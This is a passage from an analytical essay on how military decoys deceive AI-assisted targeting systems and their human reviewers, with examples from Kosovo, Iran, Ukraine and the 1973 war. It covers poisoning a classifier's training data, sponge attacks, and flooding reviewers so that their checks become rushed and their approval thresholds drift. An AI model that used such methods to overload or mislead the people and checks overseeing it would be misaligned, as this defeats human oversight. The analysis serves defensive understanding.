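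A decoy has to be more convincing when it faces more independent checks. To pass one check 80% of the time, it can fail one time in five. To pass all of three independent checks 80% of the time, it has to pass each about 93% of the time. For ten checks, that rises to about 98%, or failing only about one time in 45. Ten pictures taken at different hours and from different directions come closer to ten independent checks than ten pictures from the same angle.

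Some additions cost little. Volunteers in the Russian city of Novosibirsk wrap heating wire around dummy soldiers, the BBC reports, and the metal reflectors in the RAND study were cheap and portable. These may fool a sensor that detects only a warm shape or a strong echo. The cost probably rises most when the enemy can see how heat spreads across an engine or which parts of a tank reflect radar. The available prices aren't enough to work out how steeply it rises, because a plywood gun made by volunteers and a company's inflatable rocket launcher differ in much more than their signatures.

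The crews and vehicles that make a dummy convincing can also be worth more than the dummy. Ukrainian teams stay near their false Patriots to move the launchers and radar, and their activity after a strike helps convince the Russians that they hit something real. Euromaidan Press, summarizing Forbes, reports that convincing wooden Leopard tanks need military trucks to move them. One Ukrainian company built a dummy HIMARS on a working truck, which exposed the crew driving it to Russian missiles. A person involved told Ukrainska Pravda that while it was moving, only an expert could tell it from the original, by the sound of its gears.

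Both views are plausible because they assume different enemies. Medium-quality decoys make sense against a drone crew with a blurred picture and a few minutes to fire. An enemy with radar satellites, clear video and several days to watch can expose a dummy that would fool the drone crew. Alexander and Burlison accept that some conflicts will require very high-quality decoys, but they argue that even a strong enemy will struggle with jamming, limited processing power and too few analysts. They may be right about a fast-moving battle. But an enemy can photograph a fixed air-defense site for weeks before a war, so the more expensive decoy is probably worth considering there.

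An army can also mix cheap decoys with more realistic ones. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, suggested protecting a delivery of Archer self-propelled guns with nine dummies: three inflatable, three plywood and three high-precision. The cheap ones would occupy more sites, while the high-precision ones would have a better chance of passing close inspection. Kamyshin gave no test results for this ratio.

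The decoy maker who spoke anonymously to Ukrainska Pravda said that, according to unnamed military experts, proper use of dummies could reduce equipment losses by 30% to 50%. This is weak evidence because it is secondhand and comes from someone who makes decoys. The same person warned that careless use of dummies can do harm, because the Russians then scout more thoroughly before they fire. That warning is more credible because it goes against a manufacturer's interest.

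## How each side learns whether a decoy worked

A decoy stays useful until the enemy discovers it, which is often impossible from the images that misled the enemy. An army that has fired at a dummy must realize its mistake before it can correct its classifier or warn its reviewers. The deceiver also has to guess whether the decoy worked, because neither a strike nor a week without one proves whether the enemy believed the dummy was real.

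### Counting a dummy as a kill

Battle damage assessment means working out what a strike hit and how badly. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* divides it into three questions: what physical damage the weapon did, whether the target can still function, and how the loss affects the enemy's wider system. Analysts use satellite and drone pictures, intercepted signals, pilots' reports and informants, and can take weeks to confirm that a weapon hit the right building.

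A dummy that looks real enough to pass target review can also fool the damage assessment after the strike. An analyst who compares a picture of a convincing launcher with a later one of a burnt heap in the same place will probably record a destroyed launcher. Assessors rarely see bad dummies, because the ones that get struck have already fooled a classifier and a human reviewer. Burning fuel, a second explosion or an engine block in the wreckage may show that a launcher was real, but only if a good enough camera records it.

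Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air force hits 60 real launchers and 40 dummies, and its assessors recognize 10 of the dummies. Its records will show 90 launchers destroyed, so its targeting will appear to be right 90% of the time instead of 60%. If engineers then retrain the classifier on those 90 "confirmed" launchers, a third of the examples will be dummies. The classifier will probably become more confident about that kind of dummy, and reviewers who check its record will have more reason to trust it.

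### Kosovo in 1999

NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo shows how hard such a count is to correct, even with access to the ground. When the bombing ended in June 1999, American commanders credited it with about 120 tanks and self-propelled guns. *Disjointed War*, RAND's history of the campaign, points out that their chart did not specify whether these were destroyed, damaged or only attacked. In September, NATO lowered the figure to 93.

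The inspectors found wrecks from only 26 of the 93 strikes that NATO accepted. NATO accepted the other 67 because at least one further source, such as cockpit video or a forward air controller, supported the aircrew's report. Just Security incorrectly says that a ground team confirmed hits on 93 tanks, 26 of them completely destroyed. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the assessors' verdicts on all 181 reported strikes against tanks and self-propelled guns.

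| Assessors' verdict | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found on site | 26 |
| Hit accepted on other evidence | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

The nine decoys are only those that NATO recognized. If a pilot mistook a dummy for a tank and the cockpit camera filmed the bomb hitting it, the video would match the pilot's report, and the strike could have been counted among the 67. Other strikes on decoys may be among the 60 that nobody could confirm.

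Rebecca Grant, who had advised the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, defended the count in *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000). Across all types of vehicle, she wrote, close to half of the accepted strikes had three or more sources, and only 25 of 1,102 had hit decoys. Requiring more than one source was better than trusting pilots' memories, but extra sources expose a decoy only if at least one of them records something the decoy fails to imitate.

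The two sides also disagreed about the missing wrecks. NATO argued that the Yugoslavs had cleared them away, and Grant says they used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks as they withdrew. *Disjointed War* doubts this, because a separate team of 30 weapons specialists visited almost every reported site and found no drag marks. The RAND history adds that the Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters and little reason to risk an air attack to recover scrap.

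Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms-control agreement showed only nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999. Those declarations are also doubtful because NATO had found 26 wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns, although replacements or different categories could explain some of the gap. RAND concludes that the true damage is uncertain but that the bombing probably destroyed few vehicles outright. That seems the safer reading, but a missing wreck doesn't always mean that the bomb hit a decoy. Some bombs will have missed, and some tanks will have needed only a new track or engine.

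NATO published its recount 14 weeks after the bombing ended, too late to prevent any wasted bombs. In the 1991 Gulf War, only a ground offensive settled a similar dispute. Central Command had estimated from pilots' reports that bombing had eliminated nearly half of Iraq's elite armored divisions. CIA analysts saw far less damage in satellite pictures, and many of the tanks turned out to be working, according to Just Security.

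### Iran's surviving launchers

US estimates of how much of Iran's missile launching capability had survived the 2026 bombing rose after the bombing stopped. In early April, five weeks into the war, three sources told CNN that American intelligence believed roughly half of Iran's missile launchers were intact (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*). The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong." According to assessments from early May, Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers (*US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times).

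Bunkers and repairs account for at least part of this. American planners were short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to save some for a possible war in Asia, so they often sealed the entrances of underground sites instead of destroying what was inside. Iranian crews then dug out and reopened 50 of the 69 entrances that the United States and Israel had struck at 18 sites, according to a CNN satellite analysis summarized in i24NEWS's *Iranian missile sites being restored following US & Israel bombing campaigns*.

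The figures also depend on what counts as a surviving launcher. In early April, Israeli officials put the operational share at 20% to 25% because they excluded launchers trapped underground. Britzky and colleagues noted that the American estimate of half may have included them. If so, digging out trapped launchers can't explain the rise from half to 70%, since they were already counted. The rise would have to come from repairs, new launchers, a change of method, or strikes that analysts had wrongly recorded as kills.

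Dummies could account for some of those false kills. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, summarizing an earlier New York Times report, says that many of the places struck are believed to have held dummy installations. Militarnyi's *US Intelligence*, based on the same report, says that decoys and deep caves kept analysts from determining Iran's losses. Neither estimates the share due to decoys, and the May report doesn't mention them in explaining the surviving arsenal. No one has published a breakdown of strikes like the one for Kosovo, so we don't know how much of the Iranian figure is due to decoys.

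Counting launches instead of wrecks avoids the problem of dummies, but a force may fire fewer missiles because it is holding back rather than because it has lost its launchers. In March, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited a 90% fall in Iranian missile attacks as evidence of success. According to Militarnyi, however, Iran was deliberately limiting its fire to save equipment for a long war, and disputes within its government had weakened its command.

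The estimates have not become much firmer with time. In November, American officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said that confidence in such estimates can be "extremely low" even with all the classified information.

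### What the deceiver can observe

A dummy's owner knows it is fake and can count the missiles that hit it. But the American tank crews tested in 1993 sometimes fired at objects they had not accepted as real, so a hit shows only that the enemy thought the target worth a shot. Repeated attacks are better evidence. During the Kosovo war, NATO "destroyed" one fake Serbian bridge many times, according to *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000). Each new attack suggested to the Serbs that NATO had not recognized the bridge as fake after the previous one.

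A decoy's owner learns more slowly when the enemy does nothing. Suppose a dummy has a 30% chance of being struck each week if the enemy believes in it and no chance if the enemy has seen through it, and its owner starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. After one week without a strike, the probability that the enemy has seen through it rises only from 50% to 59%. If the owner has ten dummies of the same design and none is struck that week, the probability rises to 97%, provided that strikes on them would be independent. An army with many dummies can therefore find out much sooner that a design has stopped working, unless the enemy is holding fire because it is short of missiles.

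Publicity can also reveal whether a decoy worked. When Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published video of a dummy Kozerog launcher, it showed the Russians that this decoy had failed. A military that releases footage of a strike on a dummy and presents it as a success shows the enemy that the decoy worked. The deceiver has a reason to keep quiet too, because boasting about a wasted missile alerts the other side to a mistake its own assessors missed.

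Sometimes a deception is useful mainly for what the enemy's reaction reveals. When Maurin made the false radio call near Pokrovsk, Ukrainian troops were due to occupy the trench the next day. Their command post did not know who held it, but did know that the Russians were listening to its radio. Russian soldiers came out to check the trench, which revealed that they held it. If nobody had appeared, the Ukrainians would have learned much less, because the Russians might have missed the call, ignored it or not been there at all.

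Maurin says the unit later pretended to hold other ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere. These calls deceived people, and Maurin only proposes that similar methods would work on classifiers. Maurin also founded a decoy company and so has a commercial interest in the idea. The article suggests judging a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on it than the deceiver does, and whether it gives the deceiver freedom of action. The deceiver can apply both tests without knowing what the enemy believed.

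In a Chinese exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Red force used decoys to locate the Blue force's guns. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night attack in which Blue, using AI-assisted targeting, appeared to destroy Red's artillery. Much of what Blue hit was decoy guns and imitated signatures, and by firing it exposed its own positions. The controllers then revealed that Blue had lost more than half of its fire units. The winning commander provided the explanation, and the account doesn't separate the software's mistakes from those of the people using it.

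### Retraining the classifier

Once an army has identified a new disguise, it can collect and label pictures of it, retrain the classifier and send the update to every drone or workstation. The deceiver then changes the disguise, and the cycle repeats. In its earlier study of attacks on classifiers, RAND expected engineers to distribute such updates within hours, faster than most workshops can build a new dummy.

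Discovering a decoy usually takes longer than adapting to it. If a dummy goes unrecognized for 30 days and engineers then need two days to retrain the classifier, the dummy works for 32 days. Halving the retraining time reduces that to 31 days, while halving the discovery time reduces it to 17. Faster computers therefore help little if assessors are still counting dummies as real kills.

Labeling is also much easier for some disguises than others. Anyone who sees a photograph of a zebra-striped truck can label it "truck", so an army can build a training set as soon as someone notices that the software is missing them. A good dummy launcher also fools the person labeling the pictures, so the correct label has to come from another source, such as a captured dummy, an inspected wreck, or a sensor that the deceiver forgot to fool.

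An enemy may also try to corrupt the examples. In 2025, PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, described "counter-data" operations that include feeding false examples into an opponent's data and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another, according to Defense One. In 2022, an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute warned that adversaries were already training recognition systems on pictures of American ships at sea and in port. If such a system has learned to associate destroyers with gray, repainting one could lead the system to classify it as a container ship. But repainting ships in peacetime gives the enemy time to photograph the new color. Maurin expects a false signature to work best on first exposure, which is a reason to save a new disguise for an important operation.

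A reviewer who sees one exposed dummy and is told that its exhaust never warms up can apply the lesson to a dummy of another design. A classifier generally needs many examples, and may learn to recognize only that particular dummy. But a software update can reach every copy at once, while a warning has to reach each reviewer separately, and experienced reviewers leave. Engineers can also run the updated classifier on old pictures to check whether it now rejects real launchers. It is harder to tell whether a warning has made reviewers too suspicious.

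### Chinese proposals for training commanders

Chinese military writers want officers to practice catching these errors before a war. Defense One reports that in April 2025, PLA Daily warned that commanders could come to depend on the technology and amplify biases in its training data. PLA Daily recommended adding deception scenarios to simulations and running war games with people and machines in which officers learn to recognize and override bad advice. Later commentary proposed that instructors record when officers overrule a wrong algorithm and have them explain why.

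In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so pilots had to tell decoys from real equipment. Recent Chinese guidance also sets rules for collecting, labeling and tracking data, which are then used in training scenarios, post-exercise reviews and performance scores. Defense One reports no measurements of whether officers trained this way make better decisions.

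Exercises remove the main obstacle to learning from decoys, because the organizers know which targets are false. The organizers can tell a commander the same evening what took NATO months to work out in Kosovo, and they can give engineers correct labels. But officers practice against decoys their own side has built or imagined, and a real enemy may use others. Instructors also need to count the real targets that officers reject, because an officer scored only on rejecting wrong recommendations can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

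## Flooding reviewers with plausible targets

A deceiver can make more decoys instead of better ones, so that reviewers don't have time to check each one carefully. Each decoy has a flaw that a careful reviewer would catch, such as wheels that have left no tracks, but the reviewer moves on to the next target before noticing it.

Suppose four reviewers each spend three minutes on a cue, so together they can clear 80 an hour. Normally 60 arrive each hour, and the team keeps up. Then the enemy adds 60 decoy cues an hour, bringing the total to 120. If the reviewers still spend three minutes on each cue, the backlog grows by 40 an hour. To prevent a backlog, they would have to cut the time per cue to two minutes.

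Delays begin well before arrivals reach 80 an hour, because cues come in bunches and some take longer to check than others. In the standard queueing model, where arrivals and checking times vary at random, a cue waits about a minute and a half on average when 60 arrive each hour, and about 13 minutes when 76 do. Adding 16 decoy cues an hour could therefore give a truck-mounted launcher time to drive off before anyone looks at it.

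### What an overloaded team can do

The team can let the queue grow. After three hours of the full flood, 120 cues are waiting, and a new one will wait 90 minutes for review. The delay hardly matters for a bridge or a bunker, but a mobile launcher may have fired and left by then.

The team can also drop cues. Suppose the 60 ordinary cues include 12 real launchers and 48 harmless vehicles that the classifier mislabeled. If the team discards a third of the 120 cues at random, it loses an average of four real launchers an hour.

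Software could rank the cues and drop the lowest, but the same software has already misclassified the decoys as launchers. If it scores all 60 decoys above the ordinary cues, reviewers who take the top 80 will see every decoy and only 20 ordinary cues. Ranking works better if it uses something the deceiver did not imitate, such as whether the object has moved in the past week. Software can also record what reviewers have rejected, so that the same dummy doesn't return to the queue with every satellite pass. The deceiver then has to keep moving or replacing dummies, which is hard at 60 an hour. Flying decoys and false radio signals produce new cues more easily.

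The remaining choice is to check each cue less thoroughly. Assume that a reviewer who takes three minutes catches 90% of false targets, and that the chance of noticing the flaw is the same in every second of looking. The chance of missing it after *t* minutes is then

0.1^(*t*/3),

which is 10% after three minutes and about 22% after two. At the 45 seconds that one officer estimated for Maven, it is 56%, so a poor decoy would do nearly as well as a good one. It would take 320 cues an hour to push these four reviewers to that pace.

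If reviewers approve every false target they don't catch, they wrongly approve about five targets an hour before the flood of decoys, all of them harmless vehicles. During the flood, when they have two minutes per cue, they wrongly approve about 23 an hour, and ten of those are harmless vehicles. The decoys therefore double the danger to ordinary trucks that the deceiver never touched. Stricter reviewers would make fewer of these mistakes but let more real launchers escape.

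More reviewers would help. Six could just keep up with 120 cues an hour at three minutes each, and eight would restore the original slack. But training an image analyst takes far longer than building a plywood launcher, and a short-handed team may keep using the shortcuts it adopted during a surge after the surge ends.

### Exhausting people and computers together

A similar attack on machines, called a sponge attack, gives a machine-learning model inputs that look ordinary but take an unusual amount of computing to process. In one demonstration, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from one millisecond to six seconds.

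In *DDoD*, Tag, van Berkel and colleagues (2022) proposed extending the principle to teams of people and software, calling it Dual Denial of Decision. The attacker lowers the classifier's confidence instead of making it wrong, so that the system refers the case to a person. Enough referrals use up the staff's time and attention, and a sudden drop in confidence from software that usually works well may confuse the person who has to decide. The proposal focuses on teams in which a human makes the final decision, because an organization can add computing power much more easily than people.

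The examples are civilian, such as automatic passport gates at an airport referring so many travelers to human officers that other checks might be left short-staffed. Tag and colleagues reported no experiment, and the first question they list for future research is how vulnerable such teams are. Maurin is similarly cautious about the military version, treating it as a hypothesis that decoys use up analysts' attention or a classifier's capacity.

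A dummy launcher reaches the reviewer even though the classifier is usually confident about it, because a system like Maven needs a person's approval. The proposed defenses still apply. One is to slip in occasional cases with known answers, as companies do to check the work of people they hire online. In targeting, these could be old pictures of exposed dummies, and a reviewer who starts approving them probably needs a break or a shorter queue. Tag and colleagues also suggest giving an overloaded person more help from the AI, but that seems risky during a flood of decoys because the AI has already misjudged them.

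### Haste and fatigue in experiments

Psychologists have measured how time pressure affects people who search or compare images, though seldom military images. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior* reviews experiments that range from abstract shapes to X-ray screening. Across these experiments, people under time pressure were faster but less accurate.

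How much accuracy reviewers lose when rushed depends on how long the task takes. Face matching, in which people decide whether two pictures show the same person, normally takes five or six seconds. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which accuracy was about 60% when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds, and close to 90% when they appeared for two seconds or with no time limit. In another experiment, novices and professional examiners both did worse with two seconds than with 30. Cutting target review from three minutes to two may therefore not affect accuracy if reviewers normally find the flaw in the first minute, but it could reduce accuracy a lot if they would have opened the infrared feed in the third.

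People also rely more on software when they are hurried. The face-matching experiment found this, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it with pathology images. It measured reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI's advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). Among 28 participants, the average rose modestly, from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. More experienced participants relied on the advice less. Relying on software does harm only when the software is wrong, but a flood of decoys makes it wrong more often. In the invented queue, the share of false cues rises from 80% to 90%.

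Giving reviewers more time doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at overruling an AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. The experiment measured how long people took instead of assigning them a time, so the difficulty of the cases could explain part of the pattern. Participants with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong advice, though this was only a trend. If it holds for targeting, knowing that lives depend on the answer won't necessarily make reviewers rely less on the software.

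A flood that lasts for hours also tires reviewers. Tag and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance declined significantly over tasks of 30 to 60 minutes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested how well people detected undersea threats, a military task, with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert, but detection with its help held steady when they were tired. Tired participants were more confident in their false alarms, which is a reason not to let reviewers skip a second check just because they feel sure.

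Research on targeting is thin. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares future US Army officers with members of the public on a hypothetical target-identification task, describes behavioral research on overreliance on automation in military settings as limited. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) comes closer to a reviewer's work. Its participants viewed objects from a simulated drone in virtual reality and decided whether each was a target, while software turned the aiming mark red for "target" or blue for "non-target". In one condition the color appeared immediately but was right only 78% of the time. The experimenters kept the workload constant, so they didn't test what happens as cues multiply. None of these experiments gave people a growing queue of proposed strikes with decoys mixed in. The 22% in the worked example therefore remains an assumption.

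### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia's mixed drone attacks on Ukraine are the best-documented attempt to flood a defense with plausible targets. Russia launches foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones alongside armed Shaheds. Most of these decoys carry no warhead, but both types have a Luneburg lens, which makes them resemble Shaheds on radar. An expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* said it is hard to tell a decoy from a Shahed before shooting it down, especially at night.

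In February 2025, Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said that decoys usually made up half of the drones Russia launched (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). The share has since fallen, to about 40% in the last quarter of 2025, according to a calculation from official figures (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). In April 2026, 4,335 of 6,583 drones were armed Shahed types, leaving about 34% (Institute for Science and International Security, *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*). All of these figures rest on Ukrainian counts, and crews can't always identify what they shot at.

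Decoys tend to make up a larger share of the largest attacks, while in small, targeted ones up to 80% of the drones are armed. Russia launched 810 drones on one night in September 2025, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in a speech that nearly half were meant to complicate the picture and overload air defenses (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Zelenskyy*).

Ukrainian crews can't safely ignore suspected decoys. Anokhin notes that some carry small munitions, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new decoy drone is all Chinese parts* describes a newer model that can carry a 15-kilogram warhead, compared with up to 90 kilograms on a Shahed. Others carry reconnaissance equipment and help locate Ukrainian radars, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026), so a crew that lets one pass may give away its own position.

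According to Maurin, a decoy drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the attacker did. The defender also has one fewer missile to fire at the next Shahed, which may matter more than the money.

Ukraine responded mainly with a cheaper interceptor, the Sting, a small drone that chases other drones and costs about $2,500. If a decoy costs $10,000, the defender spends less than the attacker as long as it uses fewer than four Stings to bring it down. But $10,000 is an upper limit, and if a decoy costs $2,000, even one Sting costs more than the decoy it destroys. Interceptor drones brought down more than 150 of the attacking drones on that September night. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor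 sorties rose by nearly 55% from February to March 2026, and that by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. Crews did not have to get better at recognizing decoys, because they could afford to shoot at everything. Ukraine has also built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to wear down Russian air defenses.

Russia then switched to faster drones, launching about 350 jet-powered ones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. In the last full week of November, 1,126 of roughly 1,960 drones were jets, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Ukraine shot down 77% of them and stopped 91% of the slower Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jets got past the defenses, compared with roughly 70 slower drones. On December 6,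 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the share of jets shot down at about 80% and called the other 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Faster drones, like a flood of decoys, leave the crew fewer seconds for each target.

The effect of the decoys is hard to judge because the published totals don't separate it from the effects of distance, missiles and better navigation. Anokhin reports that only about 8% of the armed drones hit anything in some large attacks deep into Ukraine, compared with 70% to 80% in some attacks with 100 to 200 drones a day. If decoys overwhelmed the defenses, armed drones should get through more often in the largest attacks, not less. Distance probably explains part of the gap, since strikes near the front or the border give defenders less warning. Anokhin also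 argues that the big attacks serve mainly to exhaust the defenses so that expensive missiles get through, which the drones' hit rate wouldn't measure.

### From air defense to strike review

An air-defense crew has a strong reason to fire when in doubt, because ignoring a cue may let a power station be destroyed. A strike reviewer in doubt can usually wait, at the risk of letting a launcher escape. Flooding is therefore more likely to waste shots in air defense and to protect real targets in strike review, unless commanders press the reviewers to get through the whole list.

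Reviewers also work from different evidence than air-defense crews. At night, a crew may have little more than a radar echo, which a cheap lens can imitate. A reviewer normally has a picture and may spot a crude dummy in seconds, so flooding works best with decoys that take at least a minute or two to reject. Ukraine's figures cover launches and interceptions, but not how long crews looked at each drone or how often they misjudged one, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of false approvals under pressure.

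The same queueing problem arises in both jobs, and in both, false threats work better when mixed with real ones. Reviewers who know that an area contains 50 dummies could reject everything in it, but not if it also contains five launchers. Ukraine's remedy partly applies here too. Instead of either firing a missile at a doubtful target or rejecting it, a team could send a small reconnaissance drone for a closer look. That would save missiles, but someone would still have to spend time watching the video.

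## How approval rules loosen under repeated alerts

The shortcuts that a command adopts to cope with a flood of decoys can stay in force for months after the decoys run out. Commanders under pressure can accept weaker evidence, allow less time per target, let more junior officers approve strikes, or leave some kinds of target to the software alone. Any of these changes can raise the reviewers' rate of false approval, *h*, even if the enemy's decoys get no better. Leaving targets to the software raises *h* to 1 for those targets, because no reviewer can reject them.

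### The best threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why an observer makes mistakes. One is poor sensitivity, which means the observer has trouble telling real targets from false ones. The other is a badly chosen threshold, which is the amount of evidence the observer requires before calling something a target. As with a classifier, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, according to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020).

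The theory measures evidence with a likelihood ratio. If a certain picture is five times as likely to come from a real launcher as from anything else, its likelihood ratio is 5. The reviewer should approve the target if the ratio is above a threshold, *β*. To find the best threshold, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, add up the values of hitting a real target, missing one, accepting a false one and rejecting a false one, each weighted by its probability. The total is highest when

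*β* = ((1 − *q*) / *q*) × (*F* / *T*).

Here *q* is the share of cues that are real, so the first fraction is the odds that a cue is false. *F* is the value of rejecting a false target minus the value of striking it, and *T* is the value of striking a real target minus the value of missing it. For a picture with likelihood ratio *L*, the expected gain from approving is proportional to *q* × *L* × *T*, and the expected loss to (1 − *q*) × *F*. Setting the two equal and solving for *L* gives the formula for *β*.

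If approving a false target is as bad as rejecting a real one, and half the cues are real, the best threshold is 1, so the reviewer should approve whenever the evidence favors a real target at all. If the reviewer comes to believe that 80% of cues are real, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the reviewer should approve even a picture that is three times as typical of a false target as of a real one.

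The table shows how often a reviewer would approve real and false targets at different thresholds. It uses the standard model, in which the evidence from real and false targets follows two bell curves of the same width. Here, their centers are set two standard deviations apart.

| Believed share of real targets | Stakes in a real target, compared with a false one | Best threshold | Real targets approved | False targets approved |
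|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | equal | 4 | 62% | 5% |
| 50% | equal | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 80% | equal | 0.25 | 95% | 38% |
| 80% | four times as high | 0.06 | 99% | 65% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.25 makes sense if 80% of the cues are real. Out of 100 cues, the reviewer would then approve about nine more real targets and four more false ones. If only half are real, the same change adds about six real targets and 11 false ones. A deceiver therefore benefits when reviewers overestimate the share of real targets.

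People don't follow the formula exactly. Lynn and colleagues note that experiment participants adjust poorly when the payoffs change, so the formula is better at predicting which way reviewers' thresholds will move than how far.

### How an enemy could shift it

Reviewers normally see an object because software has flagged it, and the flag is itself evidence. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) therefore gives the reviewer one threshold for flagged objects and another for the rest. Suppose an area has 10 launchers and 90 other vehicles, and the classifier flags nine of each. Half of the flagged objects are launchers, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold for flagged objects is a likelihood ratio of 1. If the enemy adds 18 dummies and the classifier flags them all, only a quarter of the flagged objects are launchers. The best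 threshold then rises to 3, but reviewers who don't know about the dummies will keep using 1.

An enemy could also make reviewers overestimate the share of real targets, most easily through mistaken battle damage assessment. The air force in the earlier example hit 60 launchers and 40 dummies but recorded 90% of its targets as real. If its command assumed that 90% of new cues were real too, it would set the threshold at 0.11, whereas the true figure of 60% would put it at 0.67. In the model behind the table, its reviewers would then approve 54% of false targets instead of 21%. The correct threshold is probably above 0.67, because the recorded targets had already passed review and new cues probably include a smaller share of real ones.

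An enemy could also influence how bad the commander thinks a miss would be. If a launcher that reviewers rejected on Monday hits a barracks on Tuesday, that one strike is little evidence of how many of Wednesday's cues are real. But if it convinces the commander that missing a launcher is four times as bad as wasting a missile on a dummy, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.25, the same drop as if the commander had come to believe that 80% of cues were real. If the commander believes both, it falls to about 0.06.

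False alarms, by contrast, raise the threshold for responding to an alert. Each one lowers people's estimate of the share of alerts that are real targets. Reacting to one also wastes money and damages credibility, which makes the next false alarm seem worse. As the threshold rises, people begin to ignore real warnings.

### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

In the months before the October 1973 war, Egypt repeatedly moved troops toward the Suez Canal for exercises and then withdrew them. That spring, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, raised readiness and called up some reservists, at considerable cost, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. No attack came. In the autumn, Egypt announced another exercise, and two days before the war it publicly released some reservists. Zeira again thought war unlikely. Israel ordered a large mobilization only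 on the morning of October 6, hours before Egyptian and Syrian forces attacked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Israeli officers at first gave a build-up at the canal a 20% chance of meaning war, and only 5% after several exercises. If a false alarm and a missed attack were equally bad, then before mobilizing they would at first have needed evidence 4 times as likely if war was coming as if it wasn't, and later 19 times as likely. The spring alarm also made Zeira's judgment look better than Elazar's, which probably made a second costly mobilization harder to justify.

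Egypt deliberately used exercises as cover, so this is a real example of an enemy raising a defender's threshold. It is less clear how much the exercises contributed, because Israeli intelligence already believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel. As in Normandy, the deception supported an existing belief.

### Experiments on target frequency

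Psychologists have studied this effect mainly with baggage screening and medical images in mind. In one early experiment, participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one. This threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while people's ability to tell targets from other objects barely changed. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small experiments reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of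 the eligible comparisons had usable data.

These results fit the events of 1973 better than they fit reviewers who approve too readily. Most experiments compare rare targets with targets that appear half the time, and few test what happens when most objects are targets. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* does describe people as less cautious about calling something a target when targets are common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports on seven methods for helping people find rare targets. The only one that worked was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. A deceiver who let the enemy find several real launchers before putting out dummies might have a similar effect on reviewers, though no one has tested this.

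However, in the experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more targets when targets were rare but did not raise more false alarms when targets were frequent. Participants averaged only about one to six false alarms a session, which may have been too few to reveal a difference, although the researchers doubted that this fully explained the result.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Without feedback, people who classify objects one at a time sometimes shift the other way, widening a category as examples of it become scarce. Strike reviewers seldom get quick or reliable feedback. If they respond the same way, then late in an air campaign, when few launchers are left, they may accept objects they would have rejected in the first week.

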